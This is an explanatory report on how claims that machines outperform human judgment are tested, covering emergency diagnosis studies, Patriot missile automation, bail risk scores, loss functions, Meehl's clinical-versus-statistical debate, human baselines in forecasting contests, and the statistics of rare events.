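# How claims that machines outperform human judgment in high-stakes decisions are validated

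## What exactly is claimed when a machine is said to outperform human judgment?

When people claim that a machine outperforms human judgment, they mean that a computer system decides a certain kind of case better than the people who decide it now. Developers, hospitals, armed forces and academic researchers make such claims about emergency medicine, bail and sentencing, the choice of military targets, and air defence. Validating a claim means comparing the machine with people on cases where someone can establish the right answer, then working out whether the result would hold where the machine is meant to be used.

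In 1959, Ledley and Lusted proposed testing medical computing systems on difficult diagnostic cases. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested language models from OpenAI this way in their 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. In one part of the study, a model and two attending physicians (senior hospital doctors) each listed likely diagnoses using the records of emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing which came from the model, JMIR reports. At initial triage, the model named the right or nearly right diagnosis in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians, according to the medical reference service epocrates. When *Science* published the study in April 2026, its title no longer included the word "superhuman".

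A similar-sounding claim in air defence is that the weapon protects troops better than its crew would. Patriot, a missile system that the US Army fielded in January 1984, has an automatic mode in which the computer fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls that some in the Army preferred this mode from early on. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, thought it unsuitable against ordinary aircraft but accepts the argument for using it against ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for a person to take part in each step.

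The diagnosis claim is about answers, which someone can mark right or wrong without affecting anyone's treatment. The Patriot claim is about how many soldiers live and how many friendly aircraft return safely if the computer fires rather than the crew. Nobody can rerun the same attack with the crew in charge, so one side of that comparison is always a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under a different decision. A machine could therefore give much more accurate answers than people do without showing that its decisions would lead to better outcomes.

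### The five parts of a testable claim

In this report, a comparative claim is a claim that a machine decides better than specific people on a specific task, by a stated measure and under stated conditions. To test one, a researcher has to fix the task, the people compared, the ground truth, the conditions of use and the loss function. If the researcher leaves any of these open, two readers can accept every number in the study and still disagree about whether the machine or the people decided better.

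Brodeur and colleagues tested diagnosis at the moment of triage, which is easy to mistake for a test of triage decisions. They note that decisions in an emergency department often centre on who goes first, where the patient goes next and what to do immediately, and that diagnostic accuracy may matter less. A doctor can be sure that a patient needs a bed in intensive care without being sure of the diagnosis.

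A claim of "superhuman" performance also depends on whose performance was used as the human baseline, which the word itself doesn't specify. On many benchmarks it means only that a model scored above average human accuracy, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes. In Atari video games, researchers usually score programs on a scale where random play is 0% and a fixed human baseline is 100%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) puts human world records on the same scale, and their median is about 4,400%. Rainbow, a leading program of the time, had a median of about 200%, which is twice the human baseline but far below the records. Under the *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) reporting standard, which covers tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers state how many people took part, their qualifications,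 how they were recruited and how much time they had. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a model was compared with specialists or with whoever was available.

Ground truth is whatever the scorers take as the correct answer. For a published teaching case, it is the final diagnosis, and physicians grade how close each list of possible diagnoses came to it. Ground truth is harder to establish for bail decisions because it depends on what an arrestee would do if released, which nobody observes when a judge imposes cash bail instead.

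Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley considers that level of automation reasonable for Safeguard, but Patriot works lower down, in a more cluttered and ambiguous sky where misidentification is much more likely. In 2003 it shot down two friendly aircraft. Similar control logic can therefore be trustworthy in one setting but not in another. US policy reflects this, as the Department of War requires autonomous weapons to have shown suitable performance "under realistic conditions". But the requirement sets no human baseline, so a weapon could meet it while performing worse than its crew, or fail it while performing better.

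### The error table and the loss function

The loss function specifies how bad each kind of error is relative to the others. It can determine which decider is judged better, but people often leave it out because it looks like a bookkeeping detail. Suppose two deciders each examine the same 100 patients, 20 with internal bleeding and 80 without.

| | Decider A | Decider B |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding, flagged | 14 | 19 |
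| Bleeding, missed | 6 | 1 |
| No bleeding, left unflagged | 76 | 64 |
| No bleeding, flagged (false alarm) | 4 | 16 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 95% |
| Specificity | 95% | 80% |
| Total loss if both errors count 1 | 10 | 17 |
| Total loss if a missed case counts 10 | 64 | 26 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a decider flags: 14 of 20 for A, 19 of 20 for B. Specificity is the share of non-cases that a decider correctly leaves unflagged: 76 of 80 for A, 64 of 80 for B. Count every error equally and A is clearly better, with 90 correct decisions to B's 83. Let a missed bleed count ten times as much as a false alarm and B is better by a wide margin. Neither of them did anything differently. They draw level when a miss counts 2.4 times as much as a false alarm, so anyone who puts the ratio above 2.4 should prefer B and anyone who puts it below should prefer A. (The share of patients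 who are bleeding, the base rate, matters too: with fewer of them, B's false alarms would weigh more.)

One decider is better than another under every loss function only if it makes fewer errors of both kinds. That does happen, but higher overall accuracy doesn't prove it. A gap like the one between A and B may not reflect better or worse judgment either. Many machines produce a score, and a person picks the threshold above which the score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, so B might simply be A with a lower threshold. For this reason researchers often report AUC, the chance that a machine gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. A perfect machine gets 1.0 and a coin toss 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on any one threshold, but it leaves out how serious each kind of error is.

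Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, write the same arithmetic as a formula. They fix the cost of a missed case at 1, call the cost of a false alarm ℓ, and define the risk of a decider as

R(ℓ) = (share of all cases missed) + ℓ × (share of all cases that are false alarms).

If a miss counts as ten times as bad as a false alarm, ℓ is 0.1, and the risk is 0.064 for A and 0.026 for B. They applied the formula to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature. A false alarm was cash bail for someone who would have committed no new crime if released, and a miss was a release followed by a new crime. In the interim data, the judge did better than a risk score acting alone when a false alarm counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a miss. At lower ratios the data did not show which was better,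 and the score was not shown to be better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The trial therefore doesn't settle the question for someone who thinks a crime by a released defendant is far worse than needless cash bail. Reporting the range of ℓ over which each side does better is more honest than reporting a single accuracy figure, because readers can look up the result for their own values.

### Predicting, choosing and holding authority

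The Dane County score also shows that one "decision" can involve a prediction, a choice of action and the authority to decide, which are separate things. The Public Safety Assessment uses an arrestee's age and criminal history to predict how likely they are to miss a court date, to commit a new crime and to commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines these scores with other information, such as the county's resources, to recommend an action, either cash bail or release. The judge has the authority to decide and may ignore the recommendation.

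Predicting well does not guarantee choosing well, because a choice also requires a loss function, as the table shows, and an estimate of what each action would change. Ben-Michael and colleagues concede that their framework covers only the first of these requirements, since it scores each decision against what the arrestee would do if released. If someone would commit a new crime with or without bail, the framework counts cash bail as correct even though it prevented nothing. This can happen because some arrestees pay the bail and go free. Similarly, a doctor can identify a disease without knowing whether treatment will help the patient.

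Accuracy alone does not settle how much authority a machine should have. US policy classifies autonomous weapons mainly by the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Accuracy is not part of the definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* records that the president ordered an update of the policy in June 2026. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes. After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to engage on their own, even in self-defence, and did not need a new measurement of the radar to do so.

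Air defence has long involved handover of authority, which means letting a machine's decision take effect without a person deciding the case. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis and the Phalanx gun system can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. The best argument for allowing this has been speed, because a crew that insists on deciding every shot may be overwhelmed by a salvo of ballistic missiles. That argument is serious, but it is different from the claim that the computer judges better than a crew with time to think, and it applies only to engagements where time is that short.

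Decision support, where a machine advises and a person decides, lies between full human control and full handover. A study may therefore be comparing a person alone, a machine alone or a person with a machine, and a result for one arrangement does not apply to another. The Dane County judge went against the score's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, so an error rate for the recommendations would not be an error rate for the rulings. Brodeur and colleagues measured the model's performance alone and say that separate studies are needed of how doctors and models work together. The official arrangement can also differ from the one used in practice. Hawley considers an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated, regardless of the supervision its manual prescribes.

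### From benchmark to routine use

The lowest level of evidence for a comparative claim is the benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with an agreed way of scoring. A benchmark can show, cheaply and repeatably, that a machine gets those cases right, but not that it would do as well on cases nobody selected or tidied. Exams written for people have an extra weakness, because a good score on one, such as a bar exam, is informative only if it goes along with other abilities, as it does in humans. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that this link probably fails for machines.

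Records of past real cases provide a stronger test. They can show how a machine handles real cases with missing information and untidy notes, but not how it handles data arriving live, and they contain only what someone chose to record at the time. The Boston emergency comparison is a test of this kind.

In a silent trial, the machine runs on live cases and researchers record its decisions without anyone acting on them. This can show whether the machine stays accurate in the real setting, but not whether people would decide better with its help or whether patients would do better. *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting obstructed kidneys in infants whose AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live cases, no better than chance. The developers traced the fall to shifts in the infants' ages and in which kidney was affected, and to a change in image format. After corrections,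 the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

Hiding the output prevents automation bias (accepting a machine's output without enough checking), but it also prevents researchers from measuring how much of that bias there would be. This was true of *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a recent evaluation of chest X-ray software that kept the results from radiologists. The term "silent trial" is also used loosely. *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by Adelaide University researchers found huge variation in how teams run these trials and what they measure.

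Strong field evidence, meaning results from real decisions in the intended setting, begins with the prospective trial. Researchers plan it in advance and, in the best designs, randomly assign cases to be decided with or without the machine. Such a trial can show that the machine caused a change in decisions or outcomes, but it cannot guarantee the same change in another hospital or after the next software update. Its results also apply most directly to the arrangements it tested. The Dane County trial randomised whether the judge saw the score. Because the score never decided a case alone, Ben-Michael and colleagues could give only upper and lower limits for how it would have compared with the judge.

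The last and top level is outcomes in routine use. These can reveal rare failures and slow decline that no trial is large or long enough to catch. By themselves, they cannot show how people would have decided the same cases, because by then there may be no one left deciding without the machine. This evidence is therefore strongest when some comparison group remains, and a hospital or army that switches everything over at once loses that comparison.

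Few AI medical devices have been tested for their effect on patients' health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) reviewed every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial. In 28 of those trials, the main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health, while three trials measured an outcome such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. The count may be somewhat low because the researchers relied on the FDA's summaries for links to trials, but only a huge undercount would change the overall finding. They also accept that a lack of published evidence does not prove lax oversight, because the FDA does some of its monitoring out of public view. AuntMinnie's *Most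 FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports a proposal for prospective studies of at least 500 patients before clearance and multicentre trials of at least 2,000 afterwards.

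## Have the comparisons between experts and machines been fair?

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared two ways of predicting the same outcomes, such as whether trainees would pass a course, parolees would reoffend or psychiatric patients would recover. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the evidence in their head, while statistical prediction combines the evidence using a fixed rule that always gives the same answer for the same facts. In all but one of the studies, the rule was about as accurate as the person or more accurate.

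Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared experts with prediction rules in medicine and psychology. The rule was clearly more accurate in just under half of the studies, the two were about equally accurate in roughly as many, and the experts were clearly more accurate in eight. On average, the rule was about 10% more accurate. The experts' experience made little difference. Experts did worse relative to the rules when the evidence included an interview, although one might expect a person to have the advantage there.

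These counts show that rules rarely do worse than experts, which is a weaker finding than that they usually do better. A tie may justify using the rule, since it costs almost nothing to run, but it doesn't show that the rule's judgment is better. Later authors tend to leave out the ties when they cite this work. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) cites Meehl and Grove for the statement that machine learning and actuarial models predict better than people. Most of the rules in those older studies were short formulas, and Meehl wrote before machine learning existed in anything like its present form.

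### Why a formula can beat the expert it copies

A formula can outperform the expert whose judgments it imitates. The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave the best-known account of this result in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A linear model multiplies each piece of evidence by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes called a model "improper" if its weights were not chosen to best fit known outcomes, for instance if they were chosen to imitate an expert's judgments or were the same for every piece of evidence.

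One of Dawes's examples was an experiment by Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used a personality test to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Their judgments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Goldberg then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, without using the diagnoses. These formulas had an average correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses, and a formula with equal weights reached 0.34.

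The explanation is consistency. Split an expert's judgments into the part that a formula reproduces and whatever is left over. Let R be the correlation between the expert's judgments and the formula's, f the correlation between the formula and the outcome, and e the correlation between the leftovers and the outcome. Then

expert's correlation with the outcome = R × f + √(1 − R²) × e.

If the leftovers are only noise, because the expert was tired or had just seen a worse case, then e is zero and the expert scores R × f, which is less than f when the formula has any value. With R at 0.8 and f at 0.5, the expert scores 0.4. The expert would beat the formula only if the leftovers had a correlation with the outcome above about 0.17. The formula's advantage therefore depends on whether the leftovers contain knowledge or just noise, and researchers have to measure that for each kind of decision.

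The part of judges' decisions that risk scores don't explain probably reflects both useful information and distractions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, distinguish useful facts that a risk score lacks, such as an expression of remorse, from distractions such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, estimated the consistency of bail magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. They used 22,361 cases in which a magistrate either granted or refused a personal bond, which lets the defendant go without paying. A magistrate ruled the same way on similar cases 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, little better than a coin toss.

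The researchers also set aside the rulings that no simple formula could explain and tried to reproduce the rest with short chains of yes-or-no questions about factors such as age and past warrants. They concluded that such rules could determine at least 85% of the decisions of 17 of the 21 magistrates. But a rule that always refused a personal bond would also match most rulings, because magistrates refused one in 82.5% of all cases. The analysis also didn't include what defendants did afterwards. A formula copied from a magistrate would be more consistent than the magistrate, but if the magistrate is wrong about young defendants, the formula will repeat that error in every case involving them.

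### The broken-leg objection

Meehl supplied the most famous objection to relying on formulas. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and then a colleague hears that the professor broke a leg that morning. The formula takes no account of broken legs, because the past data contained too few of them to estimate their effect. Anyone sensible would overrule the formula. Experts who distrust formulas often argue that many of their own cases involve rare but decisive facts like this one.

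In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, David Faust and Meehl replied that a broken leg is a rare fact that anyone can verify and that almost settles the matter. Clinicians more often have only a sense that a patient is somehow different, which is hard to check and far from decisive. In the studies they reviewed, clinicians who saw the formula's answer and could change it generally did worse than the formula alone, because they made more wrong corrections than right ones. Dawes and his colleagues accepted that clinicians who overruled the formula more sparingly might beat it, but thought that nobody had studied this properly.

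Both sides accept that exceptions exist but disagree about how common they are and how well experts can recognise them. In the Harris County study, between 2% and 33% of rulings, depending on the magistrate, fitted none of the good simple formulas. When Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing records for a sample of these rulings, they traced every one to a clerical error, to charges from outside the county or to a detail that came up at the hearing but never reached the database. At the upper end of that range, exceptions are not rare, and a formula that receives the wrong charge cannot detect the error. The researchers could not check whether the magistrates' unusual rulings turned out better than the formula's would have, so the study does not show how well experts recognise exceptions.

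### Which people, and working how?

In 2015, researchers at Microsoft announced that a program had surpassed human-level performance on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The program misclassified 4.94% of the images, against a human baseline of 5.1%. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) points out that this baseline came from a single person. Another annotator, who had practised less, had an error rate of 12%, so the program's lead was narrow or wide depending on which person it was compared with.

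Goldberg's clinicians make a more convincing baseline because the comparison included the best of the 29 as well as the average. On the same diagnostic task, a simple rule was right for 70% of patients, the average clinician for 62% and the best clinician for 67%. The best person is not always the right comparison, however, because a machine that is worse than a specialist may still improve on the staff who make the decisions in a clinic that has no specialist. Beating novices does not show that a machine outperforms professionals, which is one reason to check who took part in studies that compare lay people with COMPAS, a commercial risk score, or physicians with a diagnostic model.

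The choice of comparison group can make the same score look good or poor. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a regular contest, the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one bot finished 37th of 551 entrants in summer 2025, in the top 7%. It also ranked 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, ahead of only 14.

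A panel is harder to beat than most of its members because their individual errors partly cancel out. If two doctors normally read every scan, a program should have to beat the pair. Time limits and incentives also matter. People, unlike programs, get tired and bored, and Cowley and colleagues warn that online volunteers may not be paying attention unless researchers check. In their own comparison, they paid participants roughly $15 an hour, used about a tenth of the trials to check attention and data quality, and kept 134 people after screening. Removing fatigue makes sense if the aim is to learn what people can do, but the test should include it if the machine will replace people in the last hour of a night shift.

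Equal information is harder to arrange, partly because researchers disagree about what it should mean. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) distinguished performance (how well someone does on a particular test) from competence (the underlying ability). Cowley and colleagues report that his advice includes limiting machines in the ways humans are limited, and humans in the ways machines are. In an experiment on learning from a single example, they followed the advice about limiting humans. Participants sorted computer-generated nonsense objects so that they could not draw on past experience, and saw blurred reminders so that memory mattered less.

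On difficult trials with types of object that had already appeared five times, the program was right 79.6% of the time and people 71.9%. When the type had appeared only once, the program's accuracy fell to 36.7%, while people's was 70.4%. Someone quoting only the first pair of figures could truthfully say that the machine had outperformed people, but the second pair is what matters if new types of case are likely to turn up.

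Those controls suit a study of learning, but not a test of whether a machine should run a triage desk. A doctor at work can examine the patient, ask another question, order a test or wait an hour to see what changes. A magistrate hears from both lawyers, and an air defence crew may be able to radio another unit. Studies that remove these options measure what people can do with the machine's information, not how they normally decide. Extra information does not always help, though, as Grove's finding about interviews shows. The fairest test would therefore include both people working normally and people limited to the machine's inputs, to show how much the extra information helps. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that such comparisons for judges have produced mixed results so far. Experiments put both sides on equal terms but simplify what a judge would see, while studies of real rulings keep the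 detail but require researchers to guess what would have happened otherwise.

A comparison can also be unfair to people if it scores them on something other than what they were judging. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The hotline's model predicted whether the authorities would place a child outside the home within 730 days, while the staff considered a wider set of harms. Scoring by placements alone would count it as a false alarm when a worker flagged a family that needed help but kept its child.

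Many published baselines omit the details a reader would need to spot these problems. Cowley and colleagues examined claims that language models had overtaken people on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests. Some of the underlying papers did not report how many people took part or how researchers recruited them, and several gave no measure of how much individuals differed. Wei and colleagues (2025) later reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of large AI models and concluded that the usual methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support claims of superhuman performance.

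Such omissions can favour either side. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that a previously reported difference in object recognition disappeared once people and machines worked under more equal conditions. Under the *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard, developers should report any differences between the human test and the machine's. They must also justify summarising the people's results with anything other than the mean or the measure used for the model. This would reveal when a model's best attempt had been compared with an average person's only attempt, but a developer can meet the standard and still have chosen people who are weak at the task.

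### What forecasting contests show

Forecasting contests avoid several of these problems. Organisers set the questions before anyone knows the answers, so neither side can have memorised them, and events later show who was right. When people and machines answer the same questions, neither side gets an easier set. This matters because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, a perfect record shows no skill if every question is as easy as whether the sun will rise.

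Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments are a good example of a fair comparison. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the organisers hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. The organisers then formed a team of the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals had not answered, so that a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

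*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the professionals for each round with a comparison. Zero means equal performance, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Round | Bot team's score per question | Statistically clear lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
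| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In summer 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. Metaculus had warned after the spring round that a lead too small to confirm does not prove the teams are equal, though people often call such a result a statistical tie. The summer p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the true difference could be several points in favour of either team.

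Showing that the bots are as good as the professionals for practical purposes would take something like a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers decide in advance how much worse a new method may be and then test whether it stays within that margin. The 95% confidence interval for the spring round ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots would have narrowly passed if Metaculus had set a margin of five points beforehand. They would probably have failed in summer because the result was less precise, even though the gap was smaller. Setting a margin now would not make this a valid test, because the results are already known.

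Here too, the result depended on whether individuals or teams were compared. In spring, nine of the ten professionals individually finished above every bot, even though the two teams were almost level. By summer, only four did. Pooling helped the bots more than those rankings suggest, but only if the organisers pooled good ones. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the same professionals. Asking whether "AI" forecasts as well as "people" is therefore too vague, even in a contest this carefully designed.

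Machines had a more striking win in the Metaculus Cup. In spring 2026, people took the first two places in a contest of about fifty questions, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) includes a leaderboard from August 20 that shows a bot leading the summer contest with 661 points, ahead of the nearest person's 621. De Neufville works with Preseen, but the leaderboard is Metaculus's own. AFP reported that AI systems finished first and second in September. This doesn't contradict the FutureEval result, because the Cup ranks individual entrants from a large open field, and with so few questions, luck strongly affects who comes first. The results are good evidence that the best machines are among the best forecasters, but much weaker evidence that they are better than the best people.

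ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people with unusually strong forecasting records. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and someone who answered 50% to everything would score 50. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI models had likely matched superforecasters. By October, the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8, and ordinary people averaged 62.8 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

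This comparison is less direct than the one in FutureEval. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, whereas the machines are answering different ones now. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty but, as Harford notes, acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. *The copier line* found that the superforecasters' published index fell 4.7 points in four months because the scale had moved, although their underlying adjusted score had not changed. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity and reports that language models have not matched superforecasters in its client work. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in that answer, and it concedes that its sample is small. But it is right that old forecasts are a poor substitute for a new contest on shared questions.

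Some ForecastBench questions also come with a market price, which already combines the opinions of many traders. *The copier line* analyzed 527 forecasters and found that 442 scored worse than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it. A machine could do well on such questions by staying close to the price. It would then be a useful forecaster, but its score would be little evidence of how it judges a case when nobody has supplied a good answer to start from.

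The evidence now suggests that the best AI systems are roughly as good as top human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) goes a little further, writing that they equal or beat top human performance, but says researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds of question. One kind is the conditional forecast, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Decisions about bail, surgery and missile defence all depend on conditional forecasts, and researchers can check only the forecast for the action that someone took.

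## How do rare events distort the comparison?

High-stakes decisions are often about something that almost never happens, whereas a forecasting question is usually worth asking only if the answer could go either way. Few patients with a headache have a bleed in the brain, for example, and few aircraft near a missile battery are hostile. When true cases are that rare, even an accurate person or machine will raise mostly false alarms. And when failures are that rare, showing that a machine fails less often than people do takes an enormous number of cases.

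### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a program examines 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have internal bleeding, so the base rate is 1%. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. It flags 90 of the 100 patients who are bleeding, but it also flags 990 of the 9,900 who are not. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms are true, so its positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is about 8%.

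The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of an alarm given bleeding into the chance of bleeding given an alarm:

P(bleeding given an alarm) = P(bleeding and an alarm) / P(an alarm).

Call the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the specificity c. The chance that a patient is bleeding and sets off the alarm is s × b. The chance that a patient is not bleeding and sets it off anyway is (1 − c) × (1 − b). Every alarm is one or the other, so

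positive predictive value = s × b / [s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b)].

Here is the same program at three base rates.

| Base rate | True cases in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

The program is right about 90% of patients in every row, but an alarm could mean that the patient is almost certainly bleeding or almost certainly not, depending on how common bleeding is. The 90% accuracy reported for Lavender, an Israeli program for marking people as targets, is just as hard to interpret without a base rate.

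An alarm multiplies the odds of a true case by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 9 for this program. Odds of 1 to 99 therefore become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. Substantial improvement has to come from fewer false alarms, because raising the sensitivity to 100% would lift the positive predictive value at a 1% base rate only from 8.3% to 9.2%. To make half the alarms true, the engineers would need to cut false alarms from 10% of non-cases to about 0.9%.

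A program with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. A flagged patient is eight times as likely to be bleeding as the average patient, which may be a very good reason to order a scan. The same increase in likelihood would not justify firing a missile, and in Iraq in 2003 friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Whether to act on an alarm depends on the loss function. If there is one true alarm for every 11 false ones, acting makes sense only if a missed case is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

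If 1% of patients have a condition, a doctor with 90% sensitivity and specificity would also raise 11 false alarms for every true one. It is therefore unfair to compare a machine's accuracy on a test with the share of doctors' alarms that are correct on the ward. Machines and doctors need to be assessed on the same mix of cases.

Test sets often hide this effect because their makers include as many true cases as non-cases. At a base rate of 0.1%, a researcher would have to collect 100,000 unselected cases to get 100 true ones, so a balanced set measures sensitivity with far less work. On a balanced set, the program's alarms are right 90% of the time, but a hospital that expects the same rate on its wards will instead get the result in the second or third row of the table.

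Overall accuracy can mislead even on a realistic mix of patients. A decider that never raises an alarm is right about all 9,900 patients without bleeding and wrong about the other 100, so its accuracy is 99%, compared with 90% for the program. It scores higher than a useful decider even though it detects no bleeding, a result known as the accuracy paradox. It also has the lower total loss if a miss is less than 11 times as bad as a false alarm, the same threshold as before. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately shows this failure, because a decider that never raises an alarm has a sensitivity of zero.

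### How long a clean record has to be

Developers sometimes offer a clean record as proof of safety. If a machine fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p) to the power n. Find the p that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and

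p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a machine's failure rate is 3/n, because a machine with a higher rate would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 0.3%. Showing that a machine fails less than once in 100,000 decisions takes about 300,000 decisions without a failure, or about 474,000 if one failure occurs.

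All of that only puts a ceiling on one rate. A comparative claim needs more, because the researcher has to tell two small rates apart. Suppose people fail once in 100,000 decisions and the machine is 20% better. In 300,000 decisions, people would fail about 3 times and the machine about 2.4 times, and nobody can distinguish those by counting. The usual formula for the number of cases is

n = m × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (h − m)]²,

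where h is the human failure rate and m is the machine's. The two constants set a 5% risk of declaring the machine better when it isn't and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The answer is about 12.4 million decisions, 41 times as many as the clean record needed. By then people would have failed about 124 times and the machine 99 times, a gap of 25 when chance alone typically moves the machine's count by about 10.

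That calculation assumes the human rate is already known exactly. If researchers have to measure it in the same study, they need about 28 million decisions from the machine and the same number from people. Detecting a larger improvement takes far fewer decisions. If the machine fails half as often as people and the human rate is known, 1.2 million are enough. The same arithmetic determines how many patients a clinical trial needs, including a trial of AI advice in Kenya.

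### When one fault strikes everywhere

The rule of three depends on independent trials, and copies of one program are not independent. If 1,000 hospitals each have a person in charge of triage who has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disastrous error each year, there will be an average of one disaster a year. The average would be the same if a single program replaced them all and had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fault that causes a disaster at every hospital. But over ten years the people would almost certainly have some disasters, whereas the program would have a 99% chance of having none.

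An analyst who counted those ten years as 10,000 independent hospital-years would put the program's failure rate below 3 in 10,000, when the true rate is 10 in 10,000. Since every hospital shares the fault, the ten years provide only ten independent trials, and ten trials without a failure can't rule out an annual failure rate of 25%. Repeating the same few test scenarios thousands of times has a similar effect, because software that handles a scenario correctly once may do the same thing again.

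Robotaxi companies have treated a few crashes as information about a whole fleet, which would make little sense for a human driver's mistake. In May 2025, Amazon's Zoox agreed to a software recall after a crash in Las Vegas, and Waymo recalled 1,200 vehicles after minor collisions, according to Reuters headlines in the reference list of *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). The headlines don't establish how many cars would have made the same mistake.

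A software fault can affect every car in a fleet, but human errors aren't fully independent either, since crews share training and doctors share bad guidelines. Engineers can correct a shared fault in every car, while one driver's accident teaches other drivers very little. But after an update, part of the old safety record comes from software no longer in use. Waymo pools the miles from all its software and hardware versions when it compares its cars with people, because dividing them would leave too few crashes to analyse. The resulting average describes the fleet's history better than it describes the latest release.

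### Driverless cars: from estimate to evidence

Driving is the best test of whether field evidence can overcome these problems. Crashes are visible whether a person or a machine is driving, the trillions of miles people have driven provide a baseline, and one company's vehicles have now covered a very long distance without human drivers.

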